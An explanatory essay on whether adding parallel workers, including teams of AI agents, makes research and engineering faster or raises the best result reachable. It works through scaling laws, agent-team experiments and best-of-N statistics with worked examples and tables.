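# Do parallel workers speed up research and engineering, or raise the best result it can reach?

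## What it means to go faster and what it means to get further

People who run research and engineering projects often try to improve them by adding workers. A laboratory hires more chemists, a company puts more programmers on a product, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now set hundreds or thousands of copies of one model to work on a single problem. The extra workers may produce the same result sooner. They may also produce a result that the smaller group would not have reached however long it worked. These gains are easy to confuse because, in both cases, an observer who checks on a given day sees the larger group ahead.

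Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test that gave one kind of task to groups of 10, 30 and 100 copies of a model. After two hours the group of 100 was far ahead, but with more time the groups of 10 and 30 caught up. Understanding AI, an online publication, concluded that the main advantage of the extra copies was getting the same result faster. Someone who compared the groups only at two hours would have concluded that 100 copies are simply better at the task.

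### The terms

A *worker* is a person or an AI agent that can pursue part or all of a goal alone. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool such as a code editor or a search engine carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The loop ends when the task is done or the budget runs out. The budget may be set in hours, money or tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens is a rough measure of the model's computing work.

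An *agent team* is several AI agents that work on one task at the same time and can exchange messages or files. It need not resemble a human organisation. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mostly used teams with no manager and no roles. Each agent had its own workspace, all of them could post and read notes on a shared forum, and the team's score was that of the best submission by any member. Agents that share nothing until someone picks the best result are making *independent attempts* and are not a team.

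Picking the best result is easy if there is a *verifier*, a test that scores any candidate solution without human judgment. A timer is a verifier for a program that should run fast, and a proof checker is one for a formal proof. A lot of research has no verifier. For example, no program can score whether a question was worth asking. But most experiments on agent teams use tasks that have one.

A *progress curve* plots the best result so far against elapsed time or total work spent. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, give the definition in symbols. If candidate i has score sᵢ, and the agents had spent a budget of bᵢ when they submitted it, then the height of the curve at budget b is

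S(b) = max { sᵢ : bᵢ ≤ b }.

A progress curve never falls, because a worse candidate doesn't replace a better one found earlier. It typically rises quickly, then slowly, then flattens. The *ceiling* is the level at which a given workforce's curve flattens.

### Where the workers stall and where the problem ends

The ceiling is specific to a particular workforce, though it is easily mistaken for a property of the problem. Two other limits are at least as high. The method limit is the best result anyone could get by carrying out a known method perfectly. The problem limit is the best result any method could give, including methods nobody has thought of.

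A packing puzzle illustrates the difference between going faster and getting further. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that packs polyominoes, pieces made of joined squares like those in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. No program can score above 1, and the problem's true limit may be somewhat lower, since some sets of pieces may not fill any rectangle without gaps.

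The first methods in the most successful run put each piece as low as it would go. They stalled near 0.80 because low placement leaves enclosed holes that later pieces cannot fill, and adding more workers to refine the same methods would not have fixed that. Then one agent proposed favouring spots where a piece touches as many filled squares as possible, a second made that rule fast enough to be useful, and a third extended it to the walls of the box. This team of three finished at 0.945. The best of 60 agents working alone, running the same model for the same three hours, reached 0.883. So 0.80 was roughly the limit of the first methods and 0.883 was where lone agents had stalled by then, but the problem allowed a higher score than either.

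Whether more workers help depends on which of these limits is holding a project back. At the problem limit, no workforce of any size can help. At a method limit, extra workers help only if one of them finds a different method. If the workforce has stalled below both limits, adding workers is one of several remedies. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), agents working separately slowed down on most tasks. A team whose members could communicate also levelled off, gaining only 1.4% from 30 more proposals per member. Teams that periodically discarded their session history got further, and on one task such a team ended 15% above the separate agents. Better results were evidently still possible, and changing how the agents worked achieved them without a bigger team.

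### One reading, two explanations

Some arithmetic shows why an early lead is so hard to interpret. Suppose that a lone worker's score after t hours is

S(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)).

Suppose a lone worker's score after t hours is 100(1 − e^(−t/10)). The worker's ceiling is 100, and the 10 in the exponent sets the pace, so in any ten hours the worker covers about 63% of the distance that remains. Suppose also that the score is open-ended, such as how many times faster a program runs than a reference program, so the scoring allows results above 100. After two hours the lone worker is at 18, and a team on the same task is at 63.

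A team that reaches 63 at two hours may be five times as fast as the lone worker, with the same ceiling. Its curve is then 100(1 − e^(−5t/10)), which at two hours gives 100(1 − e^(−1)), or 63, the level the lone worker reaches in ten hours. The team may equally well be no faster and have a higher ceiling. Its curve is then C(1 − e^(−t/10)), and C must be about 349 to give 63 at two hours. Twice the speed with a ceiling of about 192 also gives 63.

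| Hours | Lone worker | Team with five times the speed, ceiling 100 | Team with the same speed, ceiling 349 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 39 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 | 33 | 86 | 115 |
| 10 | 63 | 99 | 220 |
| 50 | 99 | 100 | 346 |

A gain in speed squeezes the curve along the time axis, and a gain in ceiling stretches it upward. The two effects look similar near the start. At one hour the two teams are six points apart, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. A little after three hours, the team with the high ceiling passes 100, a level the fast team never exceeds, and by 50 hours the two teams are easy to tell apart. By then the fast team's lead over the lone worker has also shrunk from 45 points to less than one.

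On a test marked out of 100, though, even 50 hours would not separate the teams, because both would finish with the maximum score. When a small team catches up with a large one at that score, the task may just have been too easy to show a difference between them.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, offers some evidence that the smooth curve above is realistic. The researchers fitted the average progress of single agents with a formula that has one parameter for the ceiling and another for the time to reach half of it. They also tried several other S-shaped formulas, and one that includes the curve above as a special case fitted the averages nearly as well. But individual tasks showed long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs, which make it hard to estimate a single project's ceiling from its first two hours.

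### Three ways to compare a large team with a small one

An *equal-deadline comparison* stops every group after the same elapsed time. It is the right test for someone who needs the best answer by a set date. In the example it gives 63 against 18, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from speed or from a higher ceiling. The ranking can also depend on the deadline. Liu and colleagues compared coding agents with past human contestants on a problem from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition with open-ended scores. The agents levelled off within a day, while the ten best humans kept improving and overtook them within days. Park and colleagues saw a similar reversal between teams and separate agents that were shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. Their team of four trailed for about the first hour and led for the rest of a 96-hour run.

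A large team with the same deadline as a lone worker also does far more work. An *equal-work comparison* removes that advantage by giving both sides the same total of worker-hours, computing power or money. Suppose the team in the example has five workers. It reaches 63 in two hours, which is ten worker-hours, and the lone worker also reaches 63 in ten hours, so they tie. If the team has ten workers, its two hours are 20 worker-hours, so the lone worker gets 20 hours, reaches 86 and wins. The ten-worker team still reaches 63 in a fifth of the time the lone worker needs, but it uses twice as many worker-hours to get there.

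Speed alone should give a team at best a tie with a lone worker who puts in the same total hours, because the lone worker could in principle do every member's share in turn. If the team comes out ahead, the lone worker must be using the time differently, such as by polishing an idea that no longer yields gains. Wang and colleagues report that a single agent on a machine-learning task averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two cooperating agents with 6 hours each raised the average by 5.4 points for the same 12 agent-hours. This counts against the idea that the pair merely did the lone agent's work faster, but it does not quite establish a higher ceiling, since the lone agent might have had a breakthrough if it had run longer.

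Equal-work comparisons are misleading when the two sides are doing different jobs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents with a shared forum that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million), so it seemed about three times as efficient per token. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Within those directories, the two groups used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Measuring work by number of agents rather than tokens can also affect the result. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so the two sides had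 equal numbers of agents but did not use equal amounts of computation.

A *run-to-plateau comparison* lets each group continue until its progress curve is flat. It is the only one of these tests that measures ceilings directly, but it requires long runs, and someone must decide what counts as flat. In the winning packing run, the score barely moved for about half an hour after the new placement rule appeared, then climbed past 0.90. Lone agents seemed to have plateaued at 0.883 after three hours, but when Park and colleagues allowed a fresh set of them up to 72 hours, the best reached 0.891. The earlier plateau was therefore not quite a ceiling, though the gain was small and the new best was still well short of the team's 0.945.

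The scale of the score can also mislead. Liu and colleagues give the example of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Raising the total from 1 to 2 is trivial, but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record, so a progress curve would look flat during the hard work.

### The argument for speed

The argument examined here is that extra workers do sooner what fewer workers would have done later. It is appealing because one person with good notes can do in sequence whatever five people do in parallel, given five times as long. The one person may need less time than that, since they have no meetings to hold or conflicting edits to fix. On this view, a larger team makes the same progress as a smaller one in less time. It should lead early, lose its lead as the smaller team approaches the same ceiling, and at best tie when both teams have done the same total work.

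The argument only needs to be right in most cases, and the packing result already looks like an exception. It depends on whether the lone worker would actually do all those things in turn. A person who has spent a year on one approach may never give another a fair try, and an agent that has stopped improving may stay stuck however long it runs. In those cases, the extra workers contribute something besides more working time.

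Even where the argument is right, a speed-up alone can be valuable. Suppose a client will use the best program available in two hours and will not look at later ones. The two teams in the example both deliver 63, and it doesn't matter to the client that one of them could have reached 346 later. For that client, a fivefold speed-up is worth as much as a ceiling three and a half times as high. Plenty of real work has a similar deadline, which comes when a grant runs out, a rival publishes, or an attacker finds the flaw before the defenders do.

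"Later" can also mean any length of time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. If that took three days, one agent would need about 82 years for the same number of agent-hours. It might solve the problem eventually, but nobody would wait that long. Understanding AI adds that in some fields, including AI research, speed can be turned into capability because early results can feed into later research. If there is no deadline, no rival and no later work that depends on the answer, a fivefold speed-up shortens the wait but doesn't change the final result.

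## Dividing one job among many workers

The fast team in the example above had five workers and was exactly five times as fast as one worker. That can happen only if the job splits into five equal parts, with nothing to do before the split or after it. In most jobs, somebody has to decide what the parts are and later put the finished parts together, while the other workers may have nothing to do.

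Suppose a review of medical papers would take one person 100 hours: two to decide which papers to include, 95 to read them and three to write the conclusions. Sixteen people can share the reading and finish it in just under six hours (95/16). But they cannot start until the list of papers exists, and nobody can write the conclusions until the reading is done. *Serial steps* are steps that cannot start until earlier ones have finished, and here the list and the conclusions take five hours however many people are available. The review takes 10.9 hours in total, so 16 people are 9.1 times as fast as one.

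### How fast a fixed job can go

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let one worker's time for the whole job be 1, and let s be the share of that time that goes on steps nobody can divide. N workers split the remaining 1 − s evenly and get through it in (1 − s)/N. Their total time is s + (1 − s)/N, and the speed-up S is the lone worker's time divided by theirs:

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

This is Amdahl's law. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. In the review s is 0.05, so no number of readers can be more than 20 times as fast as one. A hundred readers are 16.8 times as fast and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast, so the extra 900 save 51 minutes.

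The extra speed is also expensive. If all 100 readers are paid until the review is done, the employer pays for 595 worker-hours on a job that one person does in 100. In an equal-work comparison, a team that obeys Amdahl's law can match a lone worker only if the job has no serial steps, and otherwise it does worse. The team also produces the same review that one person would. Amdahl's law has no term for quality, so it supports only the argument for speed, and under it each extra worker saves less time than the one before.

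In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the computer designer Gene Amdahl defended computers with one fast processor against computers with many. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another, mostly for data housekeeping. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third of its original size, and concluded that parallel machines would run programs at most five to seven times as fast.

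Under the law, the estimate that one agent would need about 82 years to match three days' work by OpenAI's 10,000 agents is also right only if the work has no serial steps. If serial steps would take up 5% of a lone agent's time, 10,000 agents are just under 20 times as fast as one, and the lone agent needs about 60 days. If the serial share is 0.1%, it needs about seven and a half years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the serial share, which can't be inferred from the number of agents.

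Some serial steps come from the way people organise a job, and a better method removes them. Others seem to be inherent in the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several solvers could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on the others, so extra solvers have to wait. Both puzzles may need the same total computation, but more processors speed up only the easy one. Predicting the paths of many colliding bodies is like solving the hard puzzle, because each collision determines which collisions come next.

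The formal claim concerns only how the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the problem in the worst case, and it rests on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory. A problem that is serial in general may have many instances that divide easily, and a good approximation may be available in parallel when an exact answer is not. A chemist who must see the product of one reaction before choosing the next works serially, but she may skip some of the waiting if she can run all the plausible next reactions at once.

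### A larger job by the same deadline

Amdahl's law compares times for a fixed job. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories argued that this was the wrong comparison. He said timings on Sandia's 1,024-processor computer showed that Amdahl's assumptions were inappropriate for such machines. People who get more processors usually keep the running time about the same and choose a larger problem, rather than running the same problem faster.

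So fix the team's time at 1 instead, and let s be the serial share of *that* time. During the remaining 1 − s, N workers get through N(1 − s) of divisible work. A lone worker doing everything in turn would need

s + N(1 − s) = N − s(N − 1).

This is Gustafson's formula, and the speed-up it gives has no upper limit. If the 16 reviewers work for the full 100 hours, they still spend five hours on the list and the conclusions, but together they do 1,520 hours of reading in the other 95. One person would need 1,525 hours for the same review, so the speed-up is 15.25. With 100 reviewers it is about 95, compared with 16.8 under Amdahl's law.

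Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas give the same speed-up for any one job when each uses the right serial share. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives an example with ten processors in which 60% of the elapsed time is serial. Putting 0.6 into both formulas gives speed-ups of 1.6 for Amdahl and 4.6 for Gustafson, but Amdahl's formula needs the serial share of the time on one processor. One processor would need 0.6 for the serial part and ten times 0.4, or 4, for the rest, so its serial share is 0.6/4.6, about 13%. With that number, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The two laws differ in whether they assume the job stays the same size when the workforce grows.

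Gustafson replaced a question about speed with what this report calls an equal-deadline comparison. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the time of the dispute, describes his aim as solving the largest possible problem in a fixed time. It also makes the often overlooked point that a hundred times as much work does not mean a problem a hundred times as large. In a weather model, halving the distance between the points of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points and typically requires twice as many time steps, so the work rises 16-fold. A hundred times the computing power therefore makes the grid only about three times as fine.

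Working on a larger problem can produce a result that the smaller one could not. For example, a review of 16 times as many papers may detect a side effect too rare to show in the original set. But one reader with 1,525 hours would find the same side effect, so the formula gives no reason to think that a lone worker's best possible result is worse than a group's.

One exception is a field that publishes papers faster than one person can read them, where a lone reader who wants to cover everything will never finish. Gustafson's reply holds only if there is enough divisible work worth doing, and the economist Philip Trammell argues that research can absorb only so much effort. The formula also assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows, but conclusions drawn from ten thousand papers probably take longer to write than conclusions from six hundred.

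### When another worker slows the others down

In both formulas, an extra worker always helps at least slightly, because splitting the job and putting it back together takes no longer for a hundred people than for two. Fred Brooks had a different experience when he managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what became known as Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

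He gave several causes. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people who were doing the work. Someone has to divide the work again, which disrupts or discards half-finished pieces. A larger group also has to communicate more.

Adding programmers to a late project can delay it or speed it up, depending on how much work remains. Suppose four programmers are behind schedule and four more join them. For a month the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. After that, all eight work at full pace. If four person-months of work remained when the newcomers arrived, the original four would have finished in one month. The group of eight completes only two person-months in that time and needs another week for the rest. If 12 person-months remained, the original four would have needed three months, and the group of eight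 needs two and a quarter. With six person-months remaining, both groups would take the same time. Brooks's law is thus a warning about hiring late, and Brooks himself called it an oversimplification.

A new copy of an AI agent doesn't need a month of teaching, since it starts with the same skills as the others. But it must read the project's files and notes, and redividing and merging the work still takes effort.

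Communication is harder to avoid because the number of possible channels grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels, one for each pair. Four people have six, eight have 28, 16 have 120 and 100 have 4,950. Real organisations don't use all of them. A group of 100 needs just 99 if everyone talks only to a manager, but people then have to wait for the manager's decisions, which become serial steps.

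Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, put waiting and communication into one formula, the universal scalability law. If one worker's output per hour is 1, the output of N workers is

C(N) = N/(1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

Here α measures the time workers lose waiting for something they share, such as the manager or the main copy of the code, and β measures the time they lose keeping every pair of workers consistent with each other. When β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with α as the serial share. With any β above zero, the N² term in the denominator eventually outgrows the N in the numerator, so output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls.

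The table compares the formulas with s and α at 5% and β at an illustrative 0.1%. These values put the peak at about 31 workers.

| Workers | Amdahl: times faster on the same job | Gustafson: times more work in the same hours | Universal scalability law: output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 15 | 8.0 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 30 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 0.95 |

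With these values, 1,000 workers get slightly less done in an hour than one worker. The pairwise overhead of 0.1% is nearly negligible at 16 workers, so a pilot of that size would give little warning of the drop in output at 1,000.

This decline is in speed, so a team past its peak would still finish the job, but later than a smaller team. Experiments with AI agents usually measure how good the answer is when the budget runs out, and the main results of the four studies below are all scores of this kind. None of the studies compares how long a team and a lone agent take to finish the same job, so they provide only indirect evidence about Amdahl's and Brooks's claims.

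### Agents on jobs that divide and jobs that don't

The broadest of the four, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), comes from Google and MIT and compares a lone agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and combined the results. The third was a debating team, which had no coordinator and talked until it agreed. The fourth was a hybrid, with both a coordinator and direct messages between members. All of them had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, so the comparison is equal-work.

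*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog (Kim and Liu, 2026), summarised a comparison of lone AI agents and teams across 180 configurations (nine models in five arrangements on four sets of tasks). The latest version of the paper adds two sets of software tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations, and still finds that teams help on some tasks and hurt on others. On questions that a junior financial analyst might get, the lone agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the lone agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and every kind of team did worse, with relative losses of 39% to 70%.

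Judging by logs of the runs, the likely reason is that some tasks split into independent parts more easily than others. For a question about a merger, the coordinator could give one agent the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents. Only the crafting agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents took up tokens that it could have used for planning.

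Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity from 0 to 1, and the financial questions (0.407) and planning tasks (0.419) scored almost the same, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. The tasks differed in how much each step depended on the one before, which is what Amdahl's s, the serial share of a job, describes. In Amdahl's law, extra workers on a job that can't be divided sit idle and don't harm the result. But under a fixed token budget, extra agents use up tokens that a lone agent would have put toward the task, so the result gets worse.

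On the other four sets of tasks, the effects were mostly small. The best team arrangement scored 9% higher than the lone agent on web research, 6% higher on office tasks and 2% higher on command-line tasks, but 2% lower on fixing software bugs. Averaged over everything, teams scored 0.3% below the lone agent. The two software sets used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a team stops being worthwhile once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule matched 94% of the model-and-task combinations in the added sets. The formula they fitted to predict scores did less well, explaining about half of the variation in the paper's earlier version and 37% in the present one.

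The financial result seems to count against the argument that parallel workers add speed rather than raise the best result, because the teams won by a wide margin with the same total work. The logs show that the lone agent pursued one lead after another and searched too narrowly. But 4,800 tokens is only a few pages of text. A lone agent that misses a filing within that limit may find it with twice as much, and nobody raised the budget until the results stopped improving.

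The study also doesn't show how long the teams took, because it counts turns, each a round of reasoning and response, rather than time. A lone agent averaged 7.2 turns, and three debating agents averaged 26.1 in total. That is 8.7 turns each, more than the lone agent took, even if all three worked at once. But their turns were shorter, because the same budget had to cover more of them, so the team may have finished sooner.

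What the turns do show is the cost of coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns for n agents as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

For large teams, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the turns. The exponent lies between 1, where each agent would add a constant number of turns, and 2, where turns would grow with the number of channels between agents. The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, though the fit did not include teams that large. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. This resembles the peak in the universal scalability law, but it is in the share of correct answers, and a fixed budget could cause it on its own by leaving each agent less as the team grows.

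### What gets lost between agents

Dividing a line of reasoning means handing over intermediate results, and a handover can lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a short proof. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a lone agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents would write from C and pass to one another. Since M comes entirely from C, it cannot hold more information about Y than C does:

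I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. So a lone agent that makes perfect use of C can do at least as well as any team that works from M. In the example of the medical review, a colleague's summary can't contain evidence that wasn't in the papers.

The weak point is the assumption of "perfect use", because language models overlook things in long texts, and a good summary can help a reader who would get lost in the original. Tran and Kiela, at Stanford, therefore tested the idea on questions that require chaining several facts together. They gave a lone agent and five kinds of team the same cap on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. These are the average percentages of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions, for the lone agent and three of the team designs.

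| Cap on thinking tokens | Lone agent | Agents working in sequence | Two agents debating | Separate answers, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reason at all, and Tran and Kiela set that row aside. From 1,000 tokens on, the lone agent is ahead on average, and most of the teams catch up as the budget grows. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to comparing setups at the point where more budget stops improving their results, and it supports the view that dividing the work does not raise the best result. Scores for the lone agent, the debaters and the judged answers all level off at about 42%. Scores for the agents working in sequence, which depend most on handovers, level off lower.

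Part of the flattening may come from models that stop thinking early, since the token cap is only a maximum. With 1,000 tokens allowed, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used fewer than 300. The questions also have short answers that are either right or wrong, so a correct answer can't be improved. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' two agents, which beat a single agent with the same total hours, had an open-ended score and could run experiments to test their ideas.

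Tran and Kiela also looked for the point at which a lone agent loses its advantage. They replaced some of the text given to one model with random tokens. The lone agent was still ahead with 30% of the text replaced, but agents working in sequence were clearly better with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the lone agent kept its lead. Dividing the work seems to help here when one worker can no longer tell what matters in the text, and adding irrelevant sentences was not enough to cause that.

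Combining the workers' parts is a separate difficulty that is easy to observe in software. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same codebase while exchanging messages with its partner. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code. For comparison, one agent built both features by itself.

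Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Across all five models, the average shortfall was 30%. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing. Human teams might recognise these problems, but Khatua and colleagues did not test human pairs on the tasks.

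They report a pass rate but not the time taken, so it is hard to say how bad the result is. Suppose a pair finishes in half the time of a lone agent and succeeds half as often. Someone who discards failures and tries again would get working code at the same rate per hour from either, though the pair uses twice as many agents. If the pair takes as long as the lone agent, it has no advantage. The models also date from 2025, and agents' communication habits are something developers can train.

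### Groups too large to agree

A team can also grow so large that it stops reaching a conclusion. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from Harvard and NTT Research, studies a toy version of this problem. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and guesses the country. At each step of the main experiment, a random agent tells another random agent its guess, and each agent remembers only a limited number of messages. The score is the average share of agents that end up naming the right country.

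*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's report for NTT Research, describes an experiment in which groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents tried to identify a country from pieces of its flag. The score rose up to 16 agents, was about level at 32 and then declined. Larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong country, but they did worse because they split between answers. In one case the flag was France's, and many of its pieces could equally have come from Peru's. Four agents didn't have enough evidence, 16 all settled on France, and 64 split into two camps.

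The group of 64 saw so many pieces of the flag that both the right answer and its rival had plenty of support, and agents that talk to one partner at a time can keep confirming each other's mistake. The scoring also penalises disagreement, so a group that splits 60 to 40 in favour of France scores 0.6, although a simple vote would have given the right answer. In a version where every agent could see all the current guesses, changing only the instructions on how to weigh them raised the score from 0.54 to 0.81. The figure of 16 is therefore specific to this game, these agents and this way of talking, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions from it about real systems.

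The game doesn't measure speed either, because the maximum number of exchanges rises in proportion to the size of the group. But unlike a reviewer in the medical review, who could read every paper given enough time, an agent with one corner of a flag can never see the rest of it. In groups of up to 16, adding agents raised the accuracy the group could reach, because each one brought evidence that the others couldn't have gotten with more time.

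## Taking the best of many separate attempts

Workers who make independent attempts each try the whole job. Nobody has to split the work, hand anything over or wait for a colleague, so most of the overhead of coordination disappears.

The best of several attempts usually beats a typical one because attempts vary. Wang and colleagues give the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A run picked at random scores 5.4 on average. The better of two different runs picked at random averages 7.1, and the best of three, four and five average 8.0, 8.6 and 9. The second run therefore adds 1.7 points on average, and the fifth adds only 0.4.

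The gains shrink because a new attempt has to beat all the earlier ones. If the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The 11th therefore has a one in 11 chance of setting a record, and the 1,001st has a one in 1,001 chance. When higher scores quickly become rarer, new records also tend to beat old ones by smaller and smaller margins.

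### How good the best attempt is

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N independent attempts is then

μ + σa(N),

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all N draws fall below some level z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance that one draw does. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

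a(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the density of a single draw and the integral runs over all values of z. There is no simple solution for general N, but a computer can evaluate the integral easily. A good shortcut, which works in a spreadsheet, is a(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25)).

Many texts use √(2 ln N) for a(N) instead. That formula grows at the right rate for very large N, but it is too high at any N that matters here. The table uses a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

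| Attempts | a(N) | Expected best | Expected best using √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 89 | 93 |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 15 points, but the 9,000 extra attempts needed to go from 1,000 to 10,000 add only six. A better method that raised every attempt by seven points would raise the best result about as much as going from 100 attempts to 1,000.

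The gain also depends on the standard deviation, σ. If σ is 2, the best of even 10,000 attempts would be expected to reach only 58. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored high on their tasks but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little.

The formula can be quite accurate. About a hundred separate runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a machine-learning task scored out of 100 had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts from those two numbers a score of 70.3 for the best of ten runs and 81.7 for the best of 100. Wang and colleagues measured 69.1 and 81.5, although the 81.5 is close to being the highest score in their pool, since the pool held only about a hundred runs.

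### The shape of the upper tail

The best of a very large number of attempts depends on how common exceptional scores are (the upper tail of the distribution), which the mean and standard deviation don't determine. The next table compares three distributions that all have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In the bounded one, scores spread evenly between about 33 and 67. In the heavy-tailed one, doubling a score's distance above 33 makes an attempt one-eighth as likely to reach it.

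| Attempts | Bounded tail | Normal tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 65 | 67 |
| 100 | 67 | 75 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 82 | 189 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 89 | 370 |

With ten attempts, the three columns are nearly impossible to tell apart. With 10,000, the best attempt reaches 67 in one column and 370 in another. *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem* (Thiansathaporn, 2012) illustrates a standard statistical result that sorts the possible long-run behaviour of a maximum into three families, which correspond to these columns.

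One would expect a bounded tail when every worker uses the same method and that method has a limit. Wang and colleagues had agents write a fast program for a graphics chip, scored by how many times it ran per millisecond. The mean was 7.27 and the standard deviation 3.27, so the normal formula predicts 15.5 for the best of 100. The actual best was 11.8, because scores clustered just below 12. Doubling the number of agents from 50 to 100 raised the best score by only 0.06. Small teams whose members shared notes averaged 13.1, so the problem itself allowed scores above 12.

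Heavy tails are common where the result is a profit. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total profit in the samples Scherer had examined. He also simulated research as a game of darts. Each board had 100 payoffs, most of them small, with an average of $7,032. The largest payoff on a board averaged $334,532, nearly half of the average board's total. When payoffs are this uneven, one more attempt may well be worth making even after hundreds of ordinary results. A technical score can't keep rising in this way, because the problem limits how high it can go.

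### Attempts that either succeed or fail

Some jobs have no partial credit. A proof is either valid or not, and a drug candidate either passes its first test or fails it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, Scherer calculates that 108 attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success and 264 attempts give 93%. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance and three thousand give about 95%.

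If p is zero, (1 − p)^N is 1 for every N, and no number of attempts will succeed. This is a method limit for a task with a yes-or-no outcome. A worker who lacks an essential idea, and has no way of coming up with it, will fail every time. It is hard to tell from the results whether p is zero or just small. If p were 3%, a hundred attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, yet at least one of the next few hundred would probably succeed.

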